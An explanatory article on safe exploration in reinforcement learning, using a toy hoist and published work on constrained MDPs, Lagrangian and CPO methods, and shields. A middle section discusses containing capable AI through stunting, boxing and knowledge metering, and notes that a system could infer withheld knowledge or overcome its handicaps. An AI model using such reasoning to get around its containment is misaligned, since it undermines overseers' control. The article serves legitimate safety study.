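# Safe exploration and what learning agents discover about their actuators

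## What does it mean for a learning agent to know its actuators?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program, the agent, to make a series of decisions by rewarding good results. Safe exploration is the part of reinforcement learning that deals with agents learning by trial and error where some trials do irreversible harm. An actuator is any channel through which the agent changes the world, such as a motor in a robot arm, a valve in a chemical plant or a software command. An action is one use of an actuator at one moment, such as running a motor at power level 5.

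Safe exploration methods restrict an agent's actions, but their effect on the agent's knowledge of its actuators is less clear. Some proposals for keeping a capable agent harmless depend on the agent staying ignorant of its actuators.

### Learning by trial

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward (a number the agent receives after each step). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) defines the aim as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards discounted. A reward t steps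 away is multiplied by γ^t, where γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 15 steps away counts as 0.86 now.

An agent given all the probabilities and rewards can compute a good policy without trying anything, at least in small problems. Usually nobody knows them, so the agent has to take some actions partly to find out what they do. This is called exploration.

One example of the difficulty is an agent that controls a hoist with power settings 1 to 10. The reward for a lift equals the setting, and the safety margin is 8 minus the setting. At 9 and 10 the margin is negative, so the hoist fails and drops its load. At the start the agent knows the setting labels but neither of these rules. It gets a reward after each lift, and some methods also give it a reading of the margin. As a Markov decision process, the hoist has two states, working and failed, and no action leads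 back from failed to working. The best policy is to lift at 8 every time, since 8 is the highest safe setting.

The simplest exploration rule that Murphy describes, ε-greedy, takes the action that currently looks best with probability 1 − ε and a random action with probability ε. With ε at 0.1 and ten settings, the hoist agent picks each setting with a probability of at least 0.01 on every lift, so it picks 9 or 10 with a probability of at least 0.02. Over 50 lifts, the chance of a failure is at least 64%. A more sophisticated rule adds a bonus to the reward of actions the agent has rarely tried. This is worse for the hoist, because once the agent has tried settings 1 to 8, the bonus is largest at 9 and 10. In a simulator, the agent can restart after dropping a load. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that many real situations allow no restart,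 and that exploratory actions can damage objects or break safety constraints.

### What one trial reveals

When the hoist agent lifts at setting 5, it observes the reward for that setting but not for setting 9. This is called bandit feedback in the theory of bandits, which are problems with one repeated choice among several actions. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) sorts problems by what the learner finds out after each round. A news site that shows a reader one headline also gets bandit feedback, because it never finds out whether the reader would have clicked on another. An investor who buys one stock gets full feedback, because they also see how the other stocks moved.

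A learner can estimate the payoff of an action it rarely tries. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes a standard method, propensity scoring, in which the learner credits the action it took with the payoff divided by the probability of taking it, and credits every other action with zero. Suppose the hoist agent picks setting 7, whose payoff is 7, with probability 0.01. The estimate for setting 7 is 7 / 0.01 = 700 on the lifts that use it and 0 on all others, so the long-run average is the true value, 7. The estimates are very noisy, and every action must keep some minimum probability because the method divides by it. A safety method that rules out setting 9 sets its probability to zero, which leaves the learner no direct way to assess it.

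The learning rules themselves work the same way. Q-learning, a widely used method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. After a step that earned reward r and led to state s′, it applies the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)),

where η is a step size and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available next. In a table with one cell per state and action, only the cell for the action just taken moves. The cell for setting 9 keeps whatever number the programmer put there. If a neural network replaces the table, training on setting 8 will also shift the output for setting 9, because the same weights serve both. That shift is inference from similar cases, and it may be right or wrong.

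### Predicting, valuing and using

According to Murphy, a reinforcement learner may learn a value function, a policy, a model, or some combination of these. Each corresponds to a different sense of knowing an actuator.

Prediction is the ability to forecast what follows from an action, for instance that setting 9 drops the load. An agent's world-model makes these forecasts. Valuation is an estimate of how good an action is overall. Skill is the ability to use the actuator to get a wanted result, such as raising a given load to a given floor on time.

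An agent can have a forecast, a value or a policy without having the others. After a few simulated failures, a Q-learner holds a low value for setting 9 but no record of whether the load fell or the motor burned out. An agent that copies a careful human operator may lift very well at settings 6 to 8. Zhu describes the usual copying method, behaviour cloning, which adjusts the policy to make the operator's recorded actions as probable as possible. This method doesn't require the agent to forecast what any setting will do. A model that has learned from videos of hoists might forecast the crash correctly without having a value for it or a policy for running a hoist.

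In a large modern system, the policy, the forward model (which predicts what follows from an action) and the inverse model (which infers which action produced a change) may not be cleanly separate. Zhu treats them as different conditional distributions of one joint distribution over actions and observations. Some recent systems learn all three together with shared internal representations, so data that improves one may improve the others.

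Each kind of knowledge has its own test:

- **Prediction:** ask for the probability of each outcome of each setting, and compare the answers with frequencies from a simulator or a test rig.
- **Valuation:** compare the agent's estimates with the returns that the settings actually earn there, or check whether it ranks the settings correctly.
- **Skill:** set goals that only this actuator can reach, and compare the agent's success rate with that of the best possible policy.

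Knowledge narrowness means that an agent can predict or use the effects of only a small part of what its actuators can do. Valuation counts as use, because a sound estimate lets an agent properly choose or avoid a setting even without a forecast. A rough measure is the share of state-action pairs on which the agent passes each test. If a hoist has ten settings and the agent can forecast and use only settings 1 to 4, it scores four out of ten on both prediction and use. The scores need to stay separate, because an agent that copies could score well on skill and zero on prediction.

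### When skill requires prediction

Broad enough skill does bring prediction with it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved this for agents that pursue goals made of up to n sub-goals in sequence and succeed at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible policy. Their procedure poses either-or goals, in which the agent can go for one sub-goal or for another that is incompatible with it. The agent's choice of action carries information about which of the two is more likely to succeed. Enough of these choices pin down the probability P of any transition, with an error of at most

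√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P is one half and δ is 0.1, the policy of an agent that can handle 51 sub-goals reveals P to within about 0.105, and the policy of one that can handle 201 reveals it to within about 0.053. The proof needs only the policy, regardless of the agent's architecture or training. In experiments on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error still shrank in proportion to 1/√n. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to agents that act partly at random, though the model recovered from them is poorer.

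The theorem has gaps that matter for dangerous actuators. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes need not contain any model. Their bound allows large relative errors on rare transitions, which include many accidents. The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other state, which rules out irreparable harm. The hoist violates this assumption when it drops a load. So the theorem gives no reason to think that an agent with excellent skill at hoist settings 1 to 8 must know what happens at 9. A poor skill score doesn't prove ignorance either, since an agent may have a good model and plan badly with it.

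### Ignorance as a safeguard

The link between skill and prediction gives designers a reason to keep an agent's knowledge of its actuators narrow. To misuse an actuator on purpose, an agent has to plan, which requires predicting what the actuator will do. An agent that cannot predict that setting 9 drops the load cannot choose setting 9 in order to drop the load on something. This argument is appealing mainly because it doesn't depend on the agent's goals, so designers could get some safety from it before they know how to give an agent the right goals.

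Not knowing an action's consequences only prevents an agent from planning to cause them, and only until it tries the action or learns about it in some other way. The same ignorance makes accidents more likely, because an agent that has seen the reward rise from 1 to 8 has every reason to expect a reward of 9 from setting 9. An agent can also learn harmful behavior without planning. If dropping the load raised the reward in a badly designed task, a Q-learner that tried setting 9 by chance could learn to repeat it without ever predicting that the load would fall.

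An early form of the idea is "stunting", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to a chapter summary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, stunting means running an AI on slow hardware, reducing its memory or limiting the data it can process, for example to facts about peptide chemistry. Bostrom was doubtful because too much stunting leaves an ordinary dumb program, while a system that is stunted too little may overcome its handicap. A dataset that looks narrow to people may also contain circumstantial facts from which a very intelligent system could work out much more.

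*MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) was more hopeful and more specific. It proposed compressing a capable AI into a learner that retains the ability to learn and as little else as possible, then controlling what anyone teaches it, which Drexler called "knowledge metering". Restarting the system from a saved copy between tasks would stop it from accumulating what the tasks reveal. Some facts can't be inferred because they could easily have been otherwise, such as the vocabulary of a language the learner has never encountered. But Drexler conceded that it may be "extraordinarily hard to judge" how much informal knowledge of the world the learner could infer. *Epistemic exclusion* (Yudkowsky, 2015) considered an AI that would not model some chosen part of reality, and reported that nobody had investigated how to build one that would stay that way. One obvious difficulty is that most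 facts are linked to many others.

The hoist has some of both. The number 8 in its safety margin is as arbitrary as a vocabulary word, and an agent can't deduce it without readings or a manual. With two readings of the margin, an agent that assumes the relation is linear can work out the whole rule, including for settings it never tried.

### Limits on action and limits on knowledge

Stunting limits what a system knows, while Bostrom's "boxing", described in the same IEET summary, mostly limits what it can do. In boxing, people confine the AI physically and leave it only a few chosen actuators; a second version also restricts the flow of information. Stunting and boxing are easy to confuse because an agent that learns only from its own trials gets no data about actions it can't take.

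An agent with a source of data other than its own actions can know what a setting does without being able to use it. If a hoist has a mechanical stop at setting 8 and the agent has the maintenance manual, the agent knows exactly what setting 9 does but cannot select it. If someone later removes the stop, the agent can use what it already knows. With neither the manual nor the stop, the agent can select setting 9 but knows nothing about it. Other sources of data are common in practice. Murphy distinguishes on-policy methods, which learn from actions the current policy chose, from off-policy methods, which can learn from actions chosen by any source, including people. Zhu adds passive data such as video, from which a model can learn how things move and change even without a record of the actions behind them.

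Safe exploration methods start from the agent's actions and fall into a few families. A constrained Markov decision process has the agent maximise reward while keeping expected cost under a budget, for instance one dropped load in ten thousand lifts. A shield is a component outside the learner that removes or replaces actions it classifies as unsafe. For example, a governor on the hoist might change a command for 9 to an 8. Outward exploration begins with a few settings that someone has vouched for, since safe exploration is impossible without any prior knowledge, and adds more as evidence certifies them as safe. Pessimistic methods choose each action by its worst outcome among the models the agent still considers plausible, and closely related methods keep the agent near a baseline policy that has worked before. Human approval methods let the agent ask a mentor, either a person or a trusted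 policy, to act or advise in its place.

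## Can a limit on expected harm stop an agent from trying harmful actions?

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) leaves every action available to the agent and limits only the average harm. If the limit is above zero, the best policy may include some harmful actions, and an agent that starts out ignorant will usually try more of them while it learns.

### Reward, cost and budget

A CMDP adds two things to a Markov decision process: a cost function c, which puts a number on each harmful event, and a budget d. The theory goes back to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. In the standard version, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) set out in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, a policy π has a reward return and a cost return:

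J_r(π) = E[ Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ] and J_c(π) = E[ Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ],

where E is the average over the runs that the policy produces. The task is to find the policy with the highest J_r among the feasible ones, meaning those with J_c(π) ≤ d. The designers choose c and d. The agent observes the cost after each step, just as it observes the reward.

For the hoist, suppose that each lift is a separate episode and that someone repairs the hoist after a failure. The cost is 1 for a dropped load and 0 otherwise, and the budget is 0.1, or one drop in ten lifts on average. Settings 9 and 10 both have a cost of 1, so the agent does better to choose 10, which earns more. The best policy uses setting 8 for 90% of lifts and setting 10 for the other 10%. It earns 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 10 = 8.2 per lift, compared with 8 for always using setting 8. Over 50 lifts, the best policy drops about five loads on average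 and has an over 99% chance of dropping at least one.

### Turning the budget into a price

The usual way to solve a CMDP is through its Lagrangian, a function that combines the objective with the constraint:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d),

where the multiplier λ is zero or more. For a feasible policy, J_c(π) − d is zero or negative, so L is at least as large as the policy's reward return. This means that for any λ, the maximum of L over all policies, written g(λ), is an upper bound on what a feasible policy can earn. The tightest bound is the lowest one. In a finite CMDP where some policy stays below the budget, the lowest bound equals the best feasible reward, provided that policies can choose at random between actions.

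Rearranging the terms gives

L(π, λ) = E[ Σ γ^t ( r(s_t, a_t) − λ c(s_t, a_t) ) ] + λd.

The last term doesn't depend on the policy, so for a fixed λ the agent faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which each unit of cost reduces the reward by λ. Kushwaha and colleagues describe λ as the "price" of violating the constraint.

On the hoist, setting 8 is worth 8 after the penalty, and setting 10 is worth 10 − λ. Setting 9 is always worse than 10, so g(λ) = max(8, 10 − λ) + 0.1λ. This function falls until λ reaches 2, where its value is 8.2, the same figure as before, and then rises. When λ is 2, settings 8 and 10 are worth the same to the agent, and the budget fixes the 90:10 split. This λ is also the rate at which reward grows as the budget loosens, so raising d by 0.01 adds 0.02 per lift.

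### Learning the price from violations

Nobody knows the right price in advance, so Lagrangian methods learn it. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes, improves the policy on the penalised reward r − λc, and then updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + α (Ĵ_c − d)),

where α is a step size and Ĵ_c is the average cost in the batch. The price goes up when the agent is over budget and down when it is under.

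Suppose λ starts at 0, α is 0.5, a batch is 100 lifts, and the agent always finds the best setting for the current λ. At λ = 0 the best setting is 10, so all 100 loads fall and λ rises by 0.45. The agent drops 500 loads over five batches, which raises λ to 2.25, and then switches to setting 8. λ then falls by 0.05 per batch until it is below 2, and the agent goes back to setting 10 for one batch. From then on, it spends one batch at setting 10 for every nine at setting 8. The long-run average is one drop in ten lifts, which is exactly the limit, although no single batch has that rate.

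Real learners change their policies more gradually, but they have a similar problem. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, report that the multiplier λ lags behind the policy, so agents act unsafely while it is small and too cautiously once it has grown large. Their method adds an extra penalty as soon as the cost exceeds the budget, without waiting for λ to increase.

Setting the budget to zero would remove setting 10 from the best policy, but λ would still rise only after a drop. Starting λ high doesn't prevent the first drop either. At λ = 1000, a single dropped load is enough to make the agent avoid a setting, but the penalty has no effect until the agent sees a drop there or infers the risk from something similar. A high starting λ can also reduce reward. When Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, started λ at 1000 on two simple simulated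 tasks, the agents stayed within the budget but could lose a lot of reward.

### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam and colleagues proposed a different method, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which computes a new multiplier from scratch at every update. Each update goes as follows:

1. Run the current policy and record the states, actions, rewards and costs.
2. From these data, estimate the current cost return and two gradients, g and b, which give the change in reward and in cost for a small change in the policy's parameters.
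3. Find the parameter change Δ that maximises gᵀΔ, subject to bᵀΔ + J_c − d ≤ 0 and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ. The second condition, called the trust region, keeps the new policy close to the old one, because the estimates are only reliable nearby. H is a matrix that measures how much the policy's action probabilities shift.
4. If no change inside the trust region meets the budget, take a step that only lowers the cost.
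5. Shrink the step until the recorded data indicate that it meets the conditions.

The formula in step 3 follows the simplified version in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

Achiam and colleagues proved that an update from a feasible policy leaves the cost return at no more than

d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest amount, over all states, by which one step of the new policy changes the expected future cost. This is a loose guarantee. With δ at 0.01 and γ at 0.99, the overshoot could be as large as 1,400ε. Even an ε of 0.01 allows an overshoot of 14, on a scale where a cost of 1 at every step forever adds up to 100. The bound also assumes exact estimates, which a learning agent doesn't have.

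In practice, CPO did much better than its bound guaranteed. Achiam and colleagues trained simulated robots to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone, or to collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO quickly brought expected harm to the limit and held it near there. A Lagrangian learner with the same kind of policy updates was less steady. On one task, its four-legged robot stayed roughly within the limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and its expected harm rose faster than the multiplier could adjust.

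An agent that keeps its expected harm at the limit still causes, on average, all the harm the limit allows. On the hoist, a CPO agent would also end up using setting 10 for a tenth of its lifts.

### Average, tail and every-step limits

Most research on CMDPs limits the expected cost, but stricter limits exist. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews seven common formulations and works out which can be converted into, or cautiously approximated by, others. The table applies four limits to the hoist. It assumes that the agent uses setting 10 with the same probability on every lift and setting 8 otherwise.

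| Limit | Share of lifts at setting 10 | Reward per lift |
|---|---|---|
| Expected drops per lift at most 0.1 | 10% | 8.2 |
| Average drops in the worst tenth of lifts at most 0.1 | 1% | 8.02 |
| Chance of any drop in 50 lifts at most 0.1 | 0.21% | 8.004 |
| No drop on any lift | 0% | 8 |

The second row is a limit on conditional value at risk, the average harm over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. It matters most when some accidents are far worse than others. A policy that causes 100 units of harm in one run out of a thousand has the same expected harm as one that causes 0.1 units in every run. A limit on expected harm treats the two alike, while a limit on conditional value at risk counts the first as worse.

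Only the limit in the last row rules out setting 10 altogether. An agent that doesn't know which settings fail can't guarantee that it will stay within such a limit while learning by trial and error. Kushwaha and colleagues note that designers often enforce the limit with an outside mechanism such as a shield.

### Why the budget usually holds only at the end

A limit on expected harm usually applies only to the agent's final policy. According to *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026), the essential difference between safe reinforcement learning in general and safe exploration is that safe exploration also requires every intermediate policy to be safe. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), the agent may likewise earn low reward while it learns, but it must still behave safely.

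Lagrangian methods fall short of this standard because they correct a violation only after it happens. Sampling error also means that a policy that looks just within budget on a hundred runs may be over it. Many of the proofs cover only averages over the whole of training. The hoist agent that alternates between batches at 8 and batches at 10 meets such an average limit, but it drops every load in the batches at 10.

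Getting even the final policy strictly within budget takes extra data. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) gives figures for problems with S states, A actions and H steps per episode. About SAH³/ε² episodes are enough if the final policy may exceed the budget by a small amount ε. Allowing no excess raises the figure to SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²), where ζ is the amount by which the safest policy stays below the budget. The hoist has H = 1 and ζ = 0.1, so the strict version needs about 100 times as many lifts, ignoring constants and logarithms.

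### Staying within budget throughout

Ni and Kamgarpour (2025), in *A Safe Exploration Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, proved that an agent can, with high probability, keep every policy it uses within the budget. Their method maximises

J_r(π) + κ log(d − J_c(π)),

where κ is a small positive weight. The logarithm, known as a log barrier, goes to minus infinity as the unspent budget d − J_c(π) approaches zero, so the agent loses more and more by moving closer to the limit. If the hoist agent uses setting 10 with probability p, the objective is 8 + 2p + κ log(0.1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.1 − κ/2. With κ at 0.01, the agent settles on setting 10 for 9.5% of its lifts.

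The agent has to start from a policy already known to be feasible, with some budget to spare. At each update it runs the current policy many times, cautiously estimates the unspent budget, and takes a step short enough to leave at least half of it.

With this caution, the number of samples needed to get within ε of the best policy grows as ε⁻⁶, compared with ε⁻⁴ for C-NPG-PDA, a comparable method that only guarantees that violations average out to zero. For an ε of 0.1, that is 100 times as many samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. Most of the difficulty is near the limit. By Ni and Kamgarpour's bound, halving the remaining margin below the limit multiplies the runs needed for an accurate gradient by 16. They don't know whether another method could avoid the need for extra samples.

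In a small simulated grid with penalties for entering certain cells, the method stayed within the budget and came close to the best policy, using 3,000 runs per update. Estimation errors can occasionally produce a policy that is over budget. The proposed remedy is to return to an earlier policy and continue with more samples and smaller steps.

As before, an agent that stays within the budget still does some harm. In the grid, one move in ten goes astray, so the agent sometimes lands in the penalised cells and has to learn how to act there. The proof that the method finds a good policy also assumes that the policy remains random enough to explore. For softmax policies, a common type that turns learned scores into probabilities, the scores must be bounded so that every action keeps some chance of being used. A hoist agent of this type would never entirely stop using settings 9 and 10. The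 method also can't work with a budget of zero on the hoist, because no policy's expected harm could be below zero.

### Violations in current benchmarks

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, measured how far agents go over budget during training. Their benchmark has eight simulated robot tasks, and each agent trained for 500 million steps with a budget of 25 cost units per episode. For four of the methods, they averaged the overshoot across the whole of training:

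- P3O, which raises a penalty while the agent is over budget, learned fastest on average but had the worst record on nearly every task. In a task where a humanoid robot must walk without exceeding a speed limit, its average overshoot was more than the entire budget.
- PPOLag, a standard Lagrangian method, overshot more than PPOPID, a version that damps the swings of the multiplier, on every task where either of them went over.
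- FOCOPS, which uses a trust region as CPO does, was the only one of the four that never went over budget on the humanoid speed task. It also barely learned to do that task, which probably explains its clean record.

All four methods finished the humanoid task within the budget, so a table of final results would not show how they differed. PPOLag ended within budget on 96% of the combinations of task and difficulty, although its rewards were low.

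Violations during training were also common in other recent comparisons. In *SteinGate* (2026), Lagrangian methods ran above the cost limit for long periods, and standard CPO stayed close to the limit or above it. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), which counted total violations for a simulated car, CPO had the most of any method on one task and the second most on another, while a valid safety filter that blocked unsafe actions had none. Part of CPO's total is due to slow learning, since it was still far from a settled policy when the count ended.

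Adding a limit after the agent has learned the task has mixed results. Tomilin and colleagues first trained agents with no limit, then continued training with one. On a task where a robot arm must reach a target, every method except FOCOPS ended above the limit. On a walking task the same procedure helped, because agents trained under the limit from the start had become too cautious.

### What a cost critic learns

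An agent needs an estimate of future harm to prefer actions that lead to less of it. Many CMDP methods learn this estimate with a cost critic, a second value function trained on costs. One version uses the Q-learning update but replaces reward with cost, and the best next action with the current policy's next action. In SACLag, one of the methods in CRAX, the agent favours actions with a high value of Q_r − λQ_c, where Q_r estimates future reward and Q_c, the cost critic, estimates future cost.

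The critic learns about harm mainly from harm that has happened. Before the first failure, Q_c for setting 10 is a starting value or an estimate based on other settings, as with any Q-learner. All four methods had noticeable violations on two of the CRAX navigation tasks, and Tomilin and colleagues explain that the agent "must first discover which behaviors are unsafe before it can avoid them."

An agent may also need to repeat harmful actions to keep predicting their harm accurately. SACLag trains on a store of past experience, which in CRAX held only the latest million steps out of 500 million. An agent that stops causing harm will soon have no examples of it left in the store. Its critic's estimates of harm could then drift, and only new violations would correct them.

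Some CMDP agents also learn to predict harm. In most of their experiments, Achiam and colleagues trained a model to predict the probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, and added this probability to the cost. This made the agents better at staying within the true limit.

A cost budget therefore gives an agent the kind of knowledge that stunting tries to withhold. A good cost critic ranks actions by how much harm they lead to, so if someone reversed the sign of the cost term, the agent could use the same critic to pick setting 10 because it drops the load. The agent would already know which settings to start with, though the critic wouldn't make it an expert at causing harm. The critic covers only the costs that the designers wrote down, is least reliable for actions the agent has rarely tried, and assumes that the agent keeps following its current policy afterwards.

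## How does a shield block unsafe actions, and what does it guarantee?

A shield checks each action before it takes effect, so it can prevent even the first accident. Someone has to work out beforehand which actions are dangerous in which situations, whereas a cost critic learns this mainly from harm that has already happened. If the shield's information about dangerous actions is correct, it can guarantee that the agent never breaks a given safety rule, even during training.

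### Building a shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields into reinforcement learning. Its running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent's only actuator is an inlet valve, which it can open or close. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the water level in a way that nobody knows in advance. The agent has to learn to keep the energy use low.

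The designers first write a safety specification, a precise statement of what must never happen. In the tank example, the tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds to limit wear. The designers also supply an abstraction, a simplified model of all the environment behavior that matters for safety. The abstraction needs no probabilities. For the tank, it covers the possible flows in and out and can leave out the heater.

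A program combines the specification and the abstraction into a game between the agent, which sets the valve, and the environment, which sets the flows. The tank's game has 602 states. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review in *Communications of the ACM*, describe how to solve such a game by working backwards:

1. Mark every state that breaks the specification as dangerous.
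2. Also mark every state in which, whatever the agent does, the environment has a response that leads to a dangerous state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds no new states.
4. In each unmarked state, allow only the actions that lead to another unmarked state however the environment responds.

If the valve opens when the tank holds 94 litres, the level could reach 100 before the agent may close it again. A level of 98 with one compulsory second left is therefore dangerous, as is 96 with two seconds left, so the shield blocks opening at 94. The shield allows the valve to open at 93 because the level can reach only 99 in that time. When the tank is nearly empty, the risk is that a closed valve must stay closed while up to 3 litres flow out, so the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres.

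Alshiekh and colleagues proved that such a shield enforces the specification and interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if the specification could fail in some environment that fits the abstraction, so it may block actions that are safe in the real environment. For example, if 1 litre per second always flowed out of the tank, opening the valve at 94 litres would be harmless. The shield would still block it, and the agent could never learn by trying that it was safe.

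### Before or after the learner

A shield placed before the learner gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. If the tank holds 95 litres and the valve is closed, the only action on the list is "closed". Several common learning algorithms have versions that accept such a list, but Könighofer and colleagues note that this kind of shield can be hard to add to other algorithms.

A shield placed after the learner checks each action the learner chooses, passes on safe actions and replaces unsafe ones. This works with any algorithm, including a fixed policy, and the agent needs no information about the shield. But the designers have to decide what the agent should learn when the shield replaces its action. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to the replacement action. Alshiekh and colleagues also update the agent's estimate for the action it originally chose, using either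 a penalty or the reward that the replacement earned.

These choices affect what the agent learns about its actuator. Suppose a Q-learner controls the hoist, each lift is a separate episode, all Q-values start at 0, and a shield blocks settings 9 and 10. If the shield acts after the learner chooses a setting, it replaces a 9 or 10 with 8.

| Arrangement | Value the agent learns for setting 10 |
|---|---|
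| Shield before the learner | 0, the starting value |
| Shield after, reward credited only to setting 8 | 0, the starting value |
| Shield after, reward also credited to setting 10 | 8 |
| Shield after, penalty of −1 for requesting setting 10 | −1 |

In the third row, the agent has learned that requesting 10 is as good as requesting 8, which is true only while the shield is in place. In the fourth row, it has learned to avoid requesting 10 without having to drop a load first. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that even an agent trained with penalties may keep unsafe actions in its final policy, so the shield has to stay on after training.

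In experiments, a simulated car with a shield never crashed and learned faster than one without a shield, which was still crashing at the end. Penalizing unsafe actions didn't always help. In a grid world with a moving opponent, only one agent found the best path. It received no penalties and ranked three actions at a time, and the shield chose the first safe one.

An agent can still learn well with a fixed shield, because the environment and the shield together form another Markov decision process. An algorithm that finds the best policy in an ordinary process will also find the best one in this process, although the agent may need to observe the shield's internal state, such as how long the valve has been open.

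### When every action carries some risk

A drone flying among other aircraft may have no action that rules out a collision. A shield that tolerates no risk is then impossible. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed a shield that compares each action with the safest one available. The risk of an action is the probability of reaching an unsafe state after it, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. The shield allows action a in state s if

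δ · risk(s, a) ≤ the lowest risk of any action in s,

where δ is a threshold between 0 and 1. Suppose three actions have risks of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.2, and δ is 0.5. Multiplying by δ gives 0.005, 0.01 and 0.1. The lowest risk is 0.01, so the shield allows the first two actions and blocks the third. A δ of 1 would leave only the safest action, and a δ of 0 would allow all three.

A relative threshold always leaves the agent at least one action, but the risk it permits depends on the situation. With risks of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, the same shield would allow an action that leads to disaster half the time. If one action had no risk, the shield would block every action with any risk. The shields in Pranger and Könighofer (2026), *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, use an absolute threshold instead. They allow every action whose risk is at most, say, 0.05, and fall back on the least risky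 action if none qualifies.

Designers often calculate risk over a limited number of steps, because even a tiny risk per step adds up to near certainty over an unlimited future. But calculating risk over too few steps can miss dangers that develop slowly. Jansen and colleagues tested a shield that calculated risk over ten steps in Pac-Man, a game in which ghosts chase the player. In a small maze with one ghost, the shielded agent won 84% of its training games, compared with 4% for an unshielded agent. In a larger maze with three ghosts, the figures were 7% and 1%, because ten steps were too few to keep the ghosts from surrounding the player.

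### Limiting the total risk

A threshold for each action doesn't limit the agent's total risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three steps. At each of the first two, the agent can choose between a safe action and one with a 10% risk of failure. The last step has an unavoidable 10% risk.

Suppose the limit is 20%. If the agent takes the first risky action and plays safe afterwards, its total risk of failure is 19%, so a shield that compares each action's risk with the limit allows it. If the agent survives, the risk from the second risky action onwards is also 19%, so the shield allows that too. But an agent that takes both risky actions fails with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%. Könighofer and colleagues accepted this weakness in their review because shields that keep track of past risks tend to be conservative and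 hard to compute.

Heck and colleagues proved that a shield can't always enforce a nonzero limit on risk without interfering with policies that meet it. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent to room A or room B, each room offers a safe action and a fatal one, and the risk of death must not exceed 50%. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one room meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always ends in death. When an agent in room A requests the fatal action, the shield has no way to determine whether the agent would have done the same in room B. If the shield allows the fatal action in both rooms, it fails to enforce the limit, and if it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with a policy that meets the limit. This conflict doesn't arise when the limit is zero, and an ordinary shield can then enforce the limit without blocking any safe policy.

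For limits above zero, their best shields start by allowing only the safest actions, then gradually add choices from the agent's record. Before each addition, a program calculates the highest risk of any policy the larger shield would permit, and rejects the addition if that risk exceeds the limit. In the two-room example, the shield would accept whichever fatal choice appeared first in the record and keep blocking the other. A shield can be expanded this way while the agent is operating, but only between episodes. Heck and colleagues proved that updating it after every step could let unsafe policies through.

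One test of the method used a power-management task in which the agent serves requests before a battery runs out, with a risk limit of 1%. A shield with a per-action threshold blocked nothing, and the risk stayed at 48%. The new shield held the risk to 1% and allowed 79% of the agent's choices, compared with 77% for a shield that allowed no risk. The difference was larger in a slippery corridor with a pit and a risk limit of 10%, where the new shield allowed 20% of choices and the zero-risk shield allowed 2%. Designers must know every transition probability in the environment to build these shields.

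### Shields that learn part of what they need

A recovery-based shield requires less knowledge of the environment but needs a trusted backup controller. In Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, the shield uses the agent's own experience to learn how the system moves. It does this with Gaussian processes, statistical models that give a margin of error with each forecast. For each action the agent proposes, the shield forecasts what would happen if the agent took that action once and the backup controller then ran for a fixed number of steps. It allows the action if the whole margin of error stays within the safety limits and ends in a region where the backup controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over immediately.

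The guarantee is probabilistic. If each check has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of a violation over 1,000 steps is at most 10%. This assumes that the margins of error are accurate. Early in training they sometimes weren't, and some violations occurred during that period. By the end of training, the shielded agents had no violations on any of ten simulated tasks. On the most complex task, a hopping robot, the shield intervened at every step, so the backup controller chose every action.

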